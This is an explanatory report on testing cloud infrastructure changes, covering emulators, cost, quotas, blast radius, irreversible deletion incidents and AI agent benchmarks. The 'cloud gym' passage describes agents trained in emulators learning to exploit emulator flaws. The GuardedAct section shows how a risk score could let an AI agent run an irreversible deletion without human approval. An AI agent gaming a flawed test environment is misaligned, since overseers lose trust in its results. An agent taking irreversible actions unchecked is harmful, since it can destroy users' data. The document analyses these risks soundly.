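An emulator's coverage is the share of operations it can respond to, and its fidelity is how often its responses match the cloud's. An emulator that returned "success" for every operation would have full coverage but be useless for testing.

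Bhatnagar and colleagues tested their prototype's fidelity with only 12 series of requests. It matched AWS in 11, while an emulator that the same language model wrote without state machines matched in three. That second emulator had similar coverage, but it accepted a subnet smaller than AWS allows and let a program delete a network that still contained gateways. The comparison suggests that state machines help, but 12 cases are too few to show how faithful the prototype is. The results also exclude the alignment stage, the only one that compares the emulator with the real cloud. The researchers report significant improvements with alignment but give no figures.

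The team has since released an emulator, Project Vera's *Vera AWS*, which lists 89 types of EC2 resource. In a larger test, its first version passed 187 of 260 commands (72%), compared with 122 (47%) for LocalStack. Project Vera later raised its own figure to 80% and added an emulator for Google Cloud. The comparison probably favours Vera AWS, because its developers chose the commands and it specialises in EC2.

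Even 80% is low for tests that need many commands. If each command had an independent 80% chance of working properly, a test with ten different commands would have a chance of

0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11

Real tests would do better than this, because they mostly use common commands, which emulators tend to handle well.

Better language models may not be enough to reproduce provider behaviour locally. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) uses a language model to simulate a service during a test, generating a reply to each request as it arrives. Given the service's source code, the model returned the right values in 93% of 110 scenarios, but this fell to 18% when it had only the calling program's code and records of past traffic. Without the source code, a stronger model did only slightly better, but a single example of a real response helped a great deal. One service in the experiment declined payments above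 $100, a limit that could be found only in its own code.

Cloud customers don't have the provider's source code either. Providers publish detailed documentation, so customers are better off than the model in the 18% case. But any rule missing from the documentation is as hidden as the $100 limit.

An emulator can also contain the same mistake as the code it is used to test. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, describes a restaurant's payment program that Claude models wrote. An extensive check using an emulator of the payment company's service found seven gaps in how the program handles failures, but missed a serious fault. A single test against the company's own trial service then showed that real responses had a different format from the one the program expected, which meant that a series of recovery steps could never run. The emulator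 used the same wrong format, so no test on it could have revealed the mistake.

This was application code, but the same thing can happen with infrastructure. If a language model gets a detail of AWS's documentation wrong, and engineers use that model to write both the Terraform code and the emulator, the code will pass its tests against the emulator. Aligning the emulator with the real cloud can correct the error, but only if the requests used for alignment include the one affected by it.

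### A cloud gym for AI agents

Bhatnagar and colleagues also suggest using learned emulators as a "cloud gym", where AI agents could practise managing infrastructure. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times and a program rewards it for success. In an emulator, failed attempts cost nothing and can't damage a real system. Project Vera's *Our mission* describes building such training environments as the project's central aim.

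Training an agent in a cloud gym also rewards it for exploiting the emulator's mistakes. An agent trained on Azurite would learn that it can delete a container and recreate it immediately. It would have no reason to learn to wait, and might learn not to, because waiting takes extra steps. False passes are more harmful in training than in ordinary testing because the agent may carry the habit into every system it manages.

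Emulators can distort evaluations of AI systems in the same way. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) grades infrastructure code written by language models, using the emulator LocalStack instead of AWS to avoid delays and request limits. This makes the grades easier to reproduce, but they partly measure whether the code works on LocalStack.

Some developers avoid the problem by running the real software instead of an imitation. *SREGym* (2026), for example, gives agents faults to repair in applications that run on Kubernetes. The researchers can run Kubernetes itself because it is open source, whereas nobody outside Amazon can run the actual software behind RDS or DynamoDB.

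Others train or test agents in the cloud itself. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) describes an agent that learned by working in the real web console of Alibaba's cloud. Its developers used Terraform to create the resources for each task in advance, so that a missing resource would not count as the agent's failure. The start-up Emulated sells practice environments on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Its founders argue in a talk (AI Engineer, *Emulated*, 2026) that a sandbox in a single container cannot faithfully reproduce how a cloud creates resources. They have a commercial interest in this claim, but Mazhar and colleagues' results support it.

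An agent training in the real cloud has to wait for real resources and stay within the account's limits thousands of times. Li and colleagues propose using CloudWeaver, their system for coordinating agents, to let many training sessions share the same accounts and networks, but they have not yet trained an agent this way.

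## Cost, quotas and capacity

Testing an infrastructure change in the real cloud takes money, time and account quota, as does training an agent there, and this limits how much a team can test. A change can also be faulty because of its cost or capacity needs. For example, a new network may work but triple the bill, or a plan may need servers the provider cannot supply. Few tests check for either problem.

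### What a test costs

Tests that only send requests to a storage service are cheap. In their emulator study, Mazhar and colleagues ran a set of 189 tests for one project, Orleans, 500 times, a number of runs they consider realistic for a large project that tests its changes automatically. Each run made more than 120,000 calls to Azure's storage services, and the 500 runs cost $74.50 in total, or about 15 cents each.

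An infrastructure test usually has to create machines and gateways, and the provider charges for them as long as they exist. The table estimates the hourly cost of a modest test environment, using prices for the eastern United States from two AWS pages, *Amazon Aurora* (a database service) and *Amazon VPC* (networks). The price of the transit gateway, which connects networks to each other, also comes from AWS. A NAT gateway lets servers on a private network reach the internet, and an availability zone is a separate group of data centres within a region.

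| Part of the environment | Price per hour |
|---|---|
| Two small database machines | $0.58 |
| 200 GB of database storage | $0.03 |
| NAT gateways in three availability zones | $0.135 |
| Three public internet addresses | $0.015 |
| Transit gateway connecting two networks | $0.10 |
| Total | $0.86 |

If each test keeps this environment for two hours, 500 tests cost about $860, more than eleven times as much as the Orleans runs. Larger databases raise the cost. Bytebase's *db.r6g.4xlarge pricing (Amazon Aurora)* lists a machine with 16 virtual processors at $1,515 a month, and with two of these machines the 500 tests would cost about $4,400. Neither total includes application servers or data traffic.

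Most companies could afford to test each infrastructure change, but the time it takes is a bigger problem. If each test takes two hours, a team that makes ten changes a day would need 20 hours to test them one after another. It could test them in parallel, but the account would have to hold ten environments at once. It could also test less often, but each test would cover several changes, and a failure would not show which one caused it.

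Short tests can cost as much as longer ones because AWS bills some resources for a minimum time. AWS's *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL pricing* lists a ten-minute minimum charge for a new database machine, and AWS rounds the time for a NAT gateway up to a full hour. Six ten-minute tests that each create and delete their own gateways cost as much in gateway fees as six hours of continuous use. Atlassian's team kept its gateway between tests to save time, which also avoided these repeated charges.

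Some resources deploy so slowly that a test can fail even though the code is correct. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting CloudFormation*, creating or changing an RDS database can take longer than CloudFormation's default time limit. Slow deployment is also a problem for researchers who grade infrastructure code in bulk. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a collection of coding tasks for language models, checks the files that CloudFormation would deploy without deploying them, which saves time and resources.

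### Resources left behind

The estimate assumes that every test deletes the resources it creates. When CloudFormation can't delete an old resource during an update, for example because it lacks permission, it tries three times and then drops the resource from its record. According to AWS, the update still ends with the status "complete", and the failure appears only in an accompanying note. The customer keeps paying for the resource because it still exists.

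Switching off a cloud resource does not always stop the charges. A stopped RDS database is still billed for storage and backups, and a public IP address costs the same whether or not anything uses it.

The environment in the table costs about $618 if it is left running for 30 days. If one test in 100 leaves its environment behind and nobody notices for a month, the 500 tests would leave five environments costing almost $3,100 in total, more than three times as much as the tests themselves. Leftover environments also use up quota that later tests may need.

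### Quotas differ between accounts and regions

Providers limit how much each customer can use, partly to protect other customers from sudden jumps in demand. On AWS, the quota for ordinary virtual machines counts virtual processors (vCPUs), and each account has a separate quota in each region. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default of five vCPUs for standard machines and zero for machines with graphics processors. AWS raises quotas automatically as an account's usage grows, so a new test account can have a much lower limit than an old production account.

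The same plan can therefore work in one region and fail in another. A team might plan to move the shop to a second region in an emergency. If it has never used that region, its quota there might be only five vCPUs, which is too low for even one server with eight. Customers can ask for more, but AWS requires a separate request for each region and reviews each one.

Cloud providers can also count resources toward quotas in unexpected ways. Google Cloud counts a 100-gigabyte disk of one high-availability type as 200 gigabytes, so switching to that type doubles the quota used even though the size in the code stays the same. Some new Google accounts also have a vCPU limit across all regions, so a customer with 48 vCPUs left in one region but only 32 left overall can start machines with no more than 32 vCPUs in total.

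A plan lists the resources to create, but the provider normally checks the quota only when it receives the request to create each one. By then, earlier steps of the apply may have succeeded.

### A replacement that needs twice the quota

Suppose the shop runs 20 application servers with eight vCPUs each and wants to replace them all with servers built from a new machine image. Because CloudFormation creates the new servers first, the account briefly needs room for both sets. If each environment has *n* servers with *v* vCPUs each, the highest usage during the change is

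2 × *n* × *v*

Staging has four servers of the same type, and both accounts have a quota of 256 vCPUs.

| | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|
| vCPUs before and after the change | 32 | 160 |
| vCPUs needed during the change | 64 | 320 |
| Quota | 256 | 256 |
| Result | Succeeds | AWS refuses the 13th new server |

Production is well within its quota before and after the change, but exceeds it at the peak during the change. A quota of 256 allows this kind of replacement for at most 16 servers.

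CloudFormation reverses a failed update by default, so it would delete the 12 new servers. Terraform does not undo the steps that succeeded, so if an engineer had told it to create the new servers first, the shop could end up with 32 servers, 12 of them idle, until someone intervened.

Reversing an update can hit a quota as well. Suppose an update shrinks a group of servers from 20 to 10, another team uses the freed quota, and a later step of the update fails. CloudFormation then tries to restore the 10 missing servers, and AWS refuses. An engineer can tell CloudFormation to skip the resources it can't restore, but those resources will no longer match the code. AWS warns that unless someone corrects the mismatch, later updates may fail and leave the whole stack unrecoverable.

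The shop could avoid the peak by replacing ten servers at a time, which needs 240 vCPUs. It could also delete the old servers first, but then it would have to rely on AWS having new ones available.

### Rate limits appear at scale

Providers also limit how fast a customer can send requests. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes the method, known as a token bucket. Each type of request has a bucket of tokens, every request uses one, and AWS adds new tokens at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. A request that finds the bucket empty fails. If the bucket holds *B* tokens and refills at *r* per second, then *N* requests take at least

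(*N* − *B*) / *r* seconds

when *N* is larger than *B*.

According to AWS's documentation for its China regions, the limit on creating network endpoints (private connections from a network to other services) is four requests at once, then 0.3 per second. A test that creates three endpoints never reaches this limit, but a production system with 40 needs at least two minutes to create them. If the deployment tool sends all 40 requests at once, most fail the first time.

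Amazon's programming libraries automatically retry requests rejected for exceeding API rate limits, so the apply is usually just slow. If the tool stops retrying too soon, the apply is left partly completed. All programs using the same account in a region share these limits, so a large test in the production account can also slow down or block production's own requests.

Other limits concern the size of a deployment, so a small trial can miss them. AWS allows at most 500 resources in one CloudFormation file and does not raise this limit on request. If a program generates three resources per customer, a trial with 20 customers produces 60 resources and deploys successfully. With 200 customers, the file contains 600 resources and CloudFormation rejects it, though it does so before changing anything.

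### When the provider has no machines left

A request for machines can fail even when it is within the customer's quota, because the provider may not have enough free capacity. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* lists `InstanceLimitExceeded` for a customer that has reached its quota and `InsufficientInstanceCapacity` for a shortage of free machines at AWS. Either error can also occur when a customer restarts a stopped machine. When capacity is short, AWS suggests waiting a few minutes, requesting fewer machines at once, or trying another machine type or zone.

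Capacity shortages have affected many kinds of infrastructure changes in 2026. In April, Azure customers told Computer Weekly that Microsoft was refusing them virtual machines in its UK South region and that migrations were stuck halfway (*Azure customers up in arms over ‘full’ UK South region*). In May, the virtual desktop company Workspot warned its customers about a shortage in Azure's East US region. Attempts to create, update, scale or restart machines there could fail, according to Workspot's *Azure East US Capacity Constraints Impacting Virtual Desktop Availability* (2026).

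InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers have already committed to most of AWS's large blocks of capacity through 2027. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* notes that this does not include EC2 virtual machines, and AWS keeps some capacity free for customers without commitments. But engineers who discussed the statement said they had trouble getting ordinary EC2 machines. These individual complaints do not show how often AWS refuses a request.

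A trial deployment is weak evidence that capacity will be available for the real one, because a provider's free capacity can change within minutes. A test that starts four servers at night also gives little indication of whether the provider can supply 20 the next afternoon.

Customers can pay to reserve machines in advance, which is the best protection for an important change. But reserved machines count towards the quota even while they are idle, so reserving 20 new servers would not solve the shop's quota problem. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting resource availability errors* says that a shortage can also prevent a customer from making a reservation. CloudWeaver's reservations can't help either, because they only divide what the provider has already made available.

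### The bill as a test result

Two configurations can behave identically but cost very different amounts. Suppose the shop's servers copy files to S3 storage. AWS charges 4.5 cents per gigabyte if the files travel through a NAT gateway, and nothing if they travel through a gateway endpoint, another kind of connection. A test that copies one gigabyte and checks that it arrived will pass either way. In production, copying 50,000 gigabytes a month through the NAT gateway would cost $2,250 a month.

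The cost can also change when nobody edits the code. AWS charges extra for databases that run a version of PostgreSQL whose standard support has ended. For version 12 in Ohio, the charge is 10 cents per vCPU per hour, and it doubles on 1 March 2027. The extra charge for a database with two vCPUs would then rise from about $146 a month to about $292. Microsoft is also raising prices for older types of virtual machine and for some machines and storage in certain regions (Kinane, 2026, *Azure capacity constraints in Europe*).

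Engineers learn about most application faults from errors or complaints, but an expensive configuration may produce neither. The expense shows up in the bill, but billing data usually arrives hours after the usage, and the total reflects every team, every change and the level of traffic. If a forgotten test environment costs about $21 a day, nobody would notice it from the total in an account whose daily bill normally varies by $100.

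Sudeep Chauhan, founder of the start-up Milkie Way, described an extreme case in 2020. He had used Google's Cloud Run service to run a trial version of a program that collects web pages. The program followed links in an endless loop, and he had left the limit on simultaneous copies at its default of 1,000. His $7 budget only triggered a warning, which came too late. The bill kept rising after he noticed the problem and settled at about $72,000, which Google later waived. The loop was a fault in application code, but a lower limit on copies, which is an infrastructure setting, would have kept the bill far smaller.

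### Checking quotas and prices in advance

Customers can avoid much of this by looking up their quotas and usage, setting alarms for when they approach a limit, and checking prices. CloudFormation can estimate the cost of the resources described in a file, and its optional validation warns about some requests that would exceed a quota. These checks take little time or money, and they would catch obvious mistakes such as requesting graphics processors with a quota of zero.

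They are less reliable near the limit. A check that compares the final number of servers with the quota would approve the shop's replacement, since 160 is less than 256. Another team may use up the remaining quota between the check and the apply. The displayed quota can also be wrong. While Google Cloud is gradually raising a default from 200 to 300, its console may show 300 to a customer whose limit is still 200. Google recommends using its command-line tool to find the true value. Quota checks also can't show whether machines will be available.

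Estimating the cost of a deployment requires predicting how much every resource in it will be used, as Qiao, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Statically Inferring Usage Bounds for Infrastructure as Code*. Their tool narrows the range of possible usage by working out how resources limit each other. For example, if each message in a queue starts a program once, the program cannot run more often than messages arrive. A constraint solver combines such limits into upper and lower bounds, but someone still has to estimate how many messages will arrive from outside. They tried the method on more than 1,000 real configurations.

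A low quota can be useful in a test account because it limits how many resources a runaway program can create, and therefore the resulting charges. Raising the quota to match production makes the test more realistic but removes that protection.

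## Blast radius and irreversible deletion

A low quota limits how much a runaway program can create, but not how much a faulty change can damage or delete. Engineers call everything that a faulty change can damage, directly or through dependencies, its blast radius. The term doesn't cover how likely the fault is or how badly each customer or resource is affected.

Entering the wrong name servers for the shop's domain can affect every customer without deleting any orders. Deleting the database of gift-card balances affects only the few hundred customers who hold gift cards, but each of them may lose money permanently.

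Some tools combine reach and probability in one score. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe a system called GuardedAct, which checks repairs that a language model proposes for a failing service. It scores a proposed action *a* as

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three dependency links of the one being repaired. The weight *w*(*s*) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the estimated probability that the action will degrade it. An action certain to degrade a quiet service with a weight of 0.1 scores 0.1, the same as an action with a one-in-ten chance of degrading the busiest service, which has a weight of 1. The score is useful for ranking repairs, but a team preparing for the worst case needs to know which of these risks it faces.

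### Why infrastructure faults spread

If the postage function fails, it affects little beyond the shop's checkout. Many applications depend on the same networks, DNS, identity systems (which check who may do what) and configuration stores, so a fault in one of these can stop all those applications. It can also stop the tools engineers need to repair it.

In October 2021, a routine configuration change at Facebook accidentally withdrew the routes to the company's own DNS servers (Huston and Zhang, *The Internet Runs on Names*, 2026). The company's internal login system depended on the same DNS. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable worldwide for about six hours, although the underlying network could still carry data.

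Dependencies also cross company boundaries. Google's June 2025 outage spread to Cloudflare because Workers KV, a Cloudflare storage service, kept its data on Google Cloud. Cloudflare's login service, Access, relied on Workers KV and failed too, so a business could lose its staff login even if it had never used Google Cloud. Huston and Zhang argue that in outages like these, only the extent of the hidden dependencies limited the blast radius.

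Even the provider may not know all its dependencies. The stale DNS plan in October 2025 disabled DynamoDB in one AWS region, Northern Virginia. But for about an hour and a half, customers in every region could not query Redshift with their usual AWS credentials, because Redshift looked up user groups through an API in Northern Virginia. AWS called this a defect in Redshift. The support system switched to another region as planned, but a program it relied on returned invalid data about customers' accounts, which kept legitimate users from opening support cases.

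Terraform records dependencies between the resources it manages, but many other dependencies appear in no code. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (2026) gives the example of a patch to an operating-system image that cut a service off from the network. The service's source code never mentioned the image, so a tool that traces dependencies through code would have rated the patch's impact on the service as zero. In another example, engineers rehearsed a database upgrade by checking the data and the speed of reads, but they didn't replay any writes, so they missed how the new version would behave under write load.

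Some evidence suggests that configuration faults reach further than others. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) sorts the outages that Azure and Google Cloud reported in 2020 by cause. Configuration errors were the most common cause overall and, by a wide margin, the most common cause of multi-region outages. However, 46% of the reports gave no cause, and the analysis leaves out AWS because it almost never gave one.

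A system's design can limit the blast radius in advance. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) recommends dividing a service into cells, which are complete, independent copies that each serve some of the customers. If a service has ten equal cells and one fails, 90% of requests still succeed. Cells also make testing easier, because simulating the largest load one cell can take requires far fewer resources than simulating the load of every customer. But the cells share a router that sends each request to the right one, and a fault in the router can still affect every customer.

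### A permission change at Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025, a small permission change disrupted most of the traffic through Cloudflare's network. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, described the outage the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025).

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions in a database so that its users could see the descriptions of some underlying tables. The users already had access to the tables themselves.
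2. Every five minutes, a program queried this database to build a file of "features", the traits that Cloudflare uses to tell human visitors from bots. The query did not specify which set of tables it wanted, so under the new permissions it returned duplicates.
3. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the program that handles customers' traffic, called the proxy, had reserved memory for at most 200. The duplicates took the file over that limit.
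4. Cloudflare sends each new file to its whole network within minutes, because bots change their tactics quickly. From 11:28, proxies that loaded the file failed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which kept running but scored every visitor as a likely bot. As a result, sites that block bots turned real people away. Most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed.

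The engineers had been changing the permissions gradually, one part of the database at a time. This did not limit the blast radius, because a file from any updated part went to the entire network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers at first suspected an attack because of this pattern.

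Cloudflare could have caught the fault before deployment, since it controlled all the software involved. Running the query under the new permissions and comparing the result with the previous file would have revealed the duplicates. Loading an oversized file into a test proxy would have shown that the proxy failed instead of keeping the old file. Both tests are easy to write, but an engineer would have to realise that a database permission can affect bot detection to think of them.

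The repair was simple once the engineers found the cause. They stopped producing new files, restored an old one and restarted the proxies. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally at 17:06. Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, another failure affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The company called its subsequent plan, *Code Orange* (2025), "Fail Small".

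### Degrees of reversibility

Cloudflare's fault had an enormous blast radius but was almost completely reversible, because a good copy of the file still existed. Other changes are harder to reverse, as in these examples from the shop.

| Degree | Example | How the team recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Undo in place | Someone gives the database too small a machine | Change the setting back |
| Roll back | Someone deletes an application server | Apply the old code, which creates an equivalent server with a new address |
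| Restore from backup | Someone deletes the orders database, but a snapshot exists | Create a database from the snapshot and accept that recent orders are missing |
| Rebuild | Someone deletes the orders and their snapshots | Piece the orders together from payment records and emails |
| Lost | Someone deletes delivery notes that exist nowhere else | No recovery is possible |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever made the change must be able to restore that state without help. And no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

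The third condition is easy to forget. If an engineer accidentally makes a storage bucket of customers' addresses public, they can make it private again an hour later with one click, but the team cannot take back any copies that strangers have made.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) also calls an action irreversible if compensating for it is possible but prohibitively expensive. By that definition, the shop's orders might count as lost if piecing them together cost more than they were worth.

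### Why old code does not bring back old data

Reverting the code after the encryption change would only create a second empty database, because Terraform code describes a database's settings, not its rows. Restoring the orders requires a backup, which is usually somewhat out of date.

Suppose the shop takes 40 orders an hour. An engineer saved a snapshot at 2 a.m., Terraform replaced the database at 3 p.m., and the team noticed at 5 p.m. The snapshot lacks the 520 orders from the 13 hours before the replacement. If the shop's program creates any missing tables when it starts, the new database may have collected 80 orders by 5 p.m. Switching back to the snapshot would remove those 80 from the live system, so someone has to merge the two databases. Merging can be awkward because the new database probably restarted its order numbers at 1.

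Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated the same problem with text files. An agent edited a file, and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve. They tested only four variants of a short text, so the experiment shows how restoring can destroy later work but not how often it does.

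### Safeguards that make a deletion recoverable

The Terraform code for the orders database sets `skip_final_snapshot = true`, so RDS does not save a copy before deleting the database. Teams often use this setting for test databases, where the copies would only add to the bill. RDS also makes automated backups, but according to AWS's *Introduction to backups*, it deletes them along with the database unless the customer chooses to keep them, and the example code does not include that option.

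If nobody had taken a manual snapshot, the shop could only hope that AWS support could recover the database. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* advises customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion and says that recovery might be possible for up to six days.

Deletion protection makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a database until someone switches the protection off. RDS has offered it since 2018. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), it applies in the console, on the command line and in the API, so it also blocks deletions by scripts and Terraform. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` option blocks only deletions made through Terraform. With deletion protection on, the encryption change would fail during the apply and leave the database intact. But anyone allowed to modify the database can also switch the protection off, and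 an engineer in a hurry may do so because it is blocking a plan.

A final snapshot does not prevent the deletion, but it keeps a copy of the data. If the shop had set `skip_final_snapshot` to false, RDS would have saved the orders just before deleting the database. The team could then have restored them without losing the 13 hours of data written since the nightly snapshot.

Soft delete marks a record or a whole database as deleted and hides it from users. The system destroys the data only after a retention period, perhaps 30 days. Until then, an engineer can reverse the deletion by removing the mark.

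The retention period sets a deadline for noticing the mistake. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* explains that a deleted database's backups expire on their usual schedule and RDS makes no new ones, so eventually none are left. Suppose the shop uses a database only for a report on the first of each month, and someone deletes it on the third. The accounts team will probably notice four weeks later. They could still restore the database if the retention period were 35 days, but if it were seven, every backup would have expired.

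Backups held separately protect against faults that affect both the original data and its usual backups. They need to be stored where the same command, permission or expired contract cannot lead to their deletion. A replica (a second live copy) does not provide this protection, because it copies deletions as promptly as other changes.

These safeguards reduce the harm a fault does, though they do not make it easier to detect before deployment. A team can test them in advance, for example by restoring last night's backup into an empty account and timing the restore.

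### UniSuper: a blank parameter and a one-year delay

In May 2024, Google Cloud mistakenly deleted a large part of the infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. The cause was more than a year old, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024).

In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud (a group of machines reserved for one customer) for UniSuper. They left one parameter blank, so the tool defaulted to a one-year term followed by automatic deletion. Nobody involved knew about this default. When the year ended, Google's system deleted the private cloud. It sent no warning because it warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

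UniSuper had kept duplicates of its systems in case one location failed. In a joint statement with Google Cloud, UniSuper (2024) said the deletion affected "both of these geographies". Google later described one private cloud spread over two zones of a single region. Either way, the duplicates belonged to the same subscription and were deleted with it.

UniSuper could still recover because it had backups in Google's ordinary file storage, which the deletion did not touch, and with a different provider. Staff at UniSuper and Google worked around the clock for several days to restore hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024) reports that services were fully back by 15 May.

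A trial deployment would not have caught this fault, because a private cloud with a hidden end date works normally for a year and hardly any trial lasts that long. Google could have made the tool reject a blank parameter, or used a program to read back the finished private cloud's settings and flag any end date the customer had not asked for. It could also have run its deletion software in a test system with the clock set forward a year.

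UniSuper could not run any of these tests because it had no access to the internal tool. The fund could only test whether it could rebuild its systems from its backups. Google has since retired the tool, checked all its other private clouds of this type and changed the behaviour that scheduled the deletion.

### Atlassian: the right script with the wrong identifiers

In April 2022, Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. A site holds all the Atlassian products a customer uses, along with the customer's projects, documents and user accounts. The company had meant to remove only an outdated app from each site.

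According to Atlassian (2022), one team asked another to run the deletion but gave it site IDs instead of app IDs. The API accepted both and deleted whichever app or site the ID referred to, without asking for confirmation. The deletion was immediate, with no soft delete.

The script had passed three checks before it did any damage:

- Colleagues reviewed the script, but they looked at which API it called and how, not at what the identifiers referred to.
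- A trial in staging succeeded. It could not reveal the mistake, because the production identifiers did not exist there.
- A first run in production removed the app from 30 sites without any trouble. But the team had collected the identifiers for those 30 before the misunderstanding, and they were correct.

The first production run tested the script with different input from the later run, so it wasn't a real staged rollout. If the team had run the script on the first 30 identifiers from the new list and then waited, it would have deleted 30 sites instead of 883. The wait would have been essential because Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, as the script used the normal procedure for deleting a site, and the first customer complained only eight minutes after the start. The script deleted about 38 sites a minute, so around 300 were gone by then if it worked at a steady pace.

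A dry run against production could have prevented the deletion. If the script had looked up each identifier and printed what it referred to, a list of 883 entire sites would have been hard to miss. An even simpler fix was for the API to require an app identifier in every request to delete an app.

Atlassian kept backups for 30 days, so it could restore nearly everything, but some customers waited up to 14 days. Each of its databases holds many customers' data, so restoring a whole database to its state before the deletion would have erased recent work by customers whose sites were unaffected. Engineers had to extract the deleted sites piece by piece instead.

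At first they created a new site for each lost one. This took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, partly because each new site had a new identifier while other records still contained the old one. After several days they worked out how to reuse the old identifiers, which more than halved the number of steps and cut the time per batch to about 12 hours. The deletion had also removed customers' contact details and blocked the usual support form, which required a valid site address.

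No customer lost more than five minutes of data. Atlassian then blocked bulk deletions and promised to use soft delete everywhere, with a tested way to reverse it. That November, Atlassian (2022) reported that fewer of its internal services could now delete anything and that a delay before site deletions was coming.

### When the rarer fault is the worse one

The formula for the expected damage of a change, *p* × (1 − *q*) × *h*, treats the harm *h* as a single number. For permanent loss, it helps to divide *h* into the reach of the fault and the share of what it reaches that nobody can recover. If *P* is the probability that a change causes the fault in production, *R* the number of records it reaches and *u* the unrecoverable share, then

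expected loss = *P* × *R* × *u*

The table applies this to three invented faults.

| Fault | *P* | *R* | *u* | Expected loss per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong setting garbles every record, but backups restore nearly all of them | 1% | 200,000 | 0.1% | 2 records |
| A replacement deletes one database that has no backup | 0.1% | 50,000 | 100% | 50 records |
| The same deletion, with a separately held daily backup | 0.1% | 50,000 | 1% | 0.5 records |

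The second fault is a tenth as likely as the first and affects a quarter as many records, but its expected loss is 25 times as high. A backup reduces that loss by 99%, but it doesn't make the deletion less likely or easier to detect in a test.

An average of 50 records per change may not sound alarming, but no single change loses 50 records. Nearly all of them lose none, and one in a thousand loses all 50,000. If the shop makes 50 such changes a year, the probability of losing the whole database within the year is

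1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.05

A shop that cannot survive the loss of its orders should not accept a 5% risk of it, whatever the average.

This calculation ignores interruptions. Cloudflare's outage would score close to zero, although it made many websites unavailable for hours. A team therefore has to estimate downtime separately, for example by multiplying the probability of a fault by the number of users affected and the hours they wait.

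Scoring rules can also undervalue permanent harm. GuardedAct decides whether a repair may run without human approval by calculating

confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*<sub>max</sub>) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B*<sub>max</sub> is the highest blast-radius score among the repairs being considered, and *r* is the reversibility of the action, from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues set *r* at 0.9 for rolling back a configuration and 0.1 for restarting a service. Repairs with a confidence of at least 0.6 run automatically. The system's five kinds of repair don't include deletion. But if deletion were added with an *r* of 0, one with a blast-radius score a third of *B*<sub>max</sub> would have a confidence of 0.67 and run automatically, because the formula lets a small blast radius offset irreversibility. Waghmare and Sufi instead classify an action by its least reversible effect, however few records it affects.

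### Database migrations are just as irreversible

Application developers could object that none of this is unique to infrastructure. New versions of a program often come with a database migration, a script that changes the structure of the tables. If a migration drops the column that holds customers' delivery notes, restoring the previous version of the program does not bring the notes back.

The objection is correct. What matters is whether a change touches stored data, and both application code and infrastructure code can do so.

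| | Touches no stored data | Touches stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | A new postage formula | A migration that drops a column |
| Infrastructure code | Replacing identical application servers | Replacing the orders database |

Even adding something can be hard to reverse once people use it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and someone else then added a row. Dropping the table undid the agent's change but also destroyed the other person's row. The database then looked the same as it had at the start, so a test that compared its states before and after would have passed.

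Careful developers split a risky migration into two releases. The first stops using the old column but leaves it in place, and the second drops it once nothing has needed it for a few weeks. The interval serves the same purpose as the retention period of a soft delete.

A migration acts inside the database, so RDS's automated backups survive it, and the team can restore the data from before the change. Deleting the database through the provider's API also deletes those backups, unless someone has chosen to keep them. The team can guard against this by copying its backups to a second account that neither its engineers' everyday credentials nor its deployment program can access.

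## What benchmarks show about agents on infrastructure tasks

AI agents now write infrastructure code and make changes that engineers used to make, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do it. These measurements rely on tests, which makes them harder to do well because infrastructure changes are hard to test.

Agents depend on tests even more than engineers do. While an agent works, it runs tests, reads the errors and revises its code. Its developers use tests to decide which attempts to reward during training, and later to grade it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with an automatic grader. All of this takes many test runs, so the tests have to be fast and give the same result each time. A unit test of the postage function is therefore much more suitable than a two-hour deployment.

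### Feedback, reward and grade

*Engineering as Code* (2026) attributes recent progress in programming, mathematics and chip design to automated checks that take under a second and always give the same result for the same answer, which makes reinforcement learning effective. But even for ordinary code, test cases may be missing or unreliable once an agent works on a whole project (*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, 2026).

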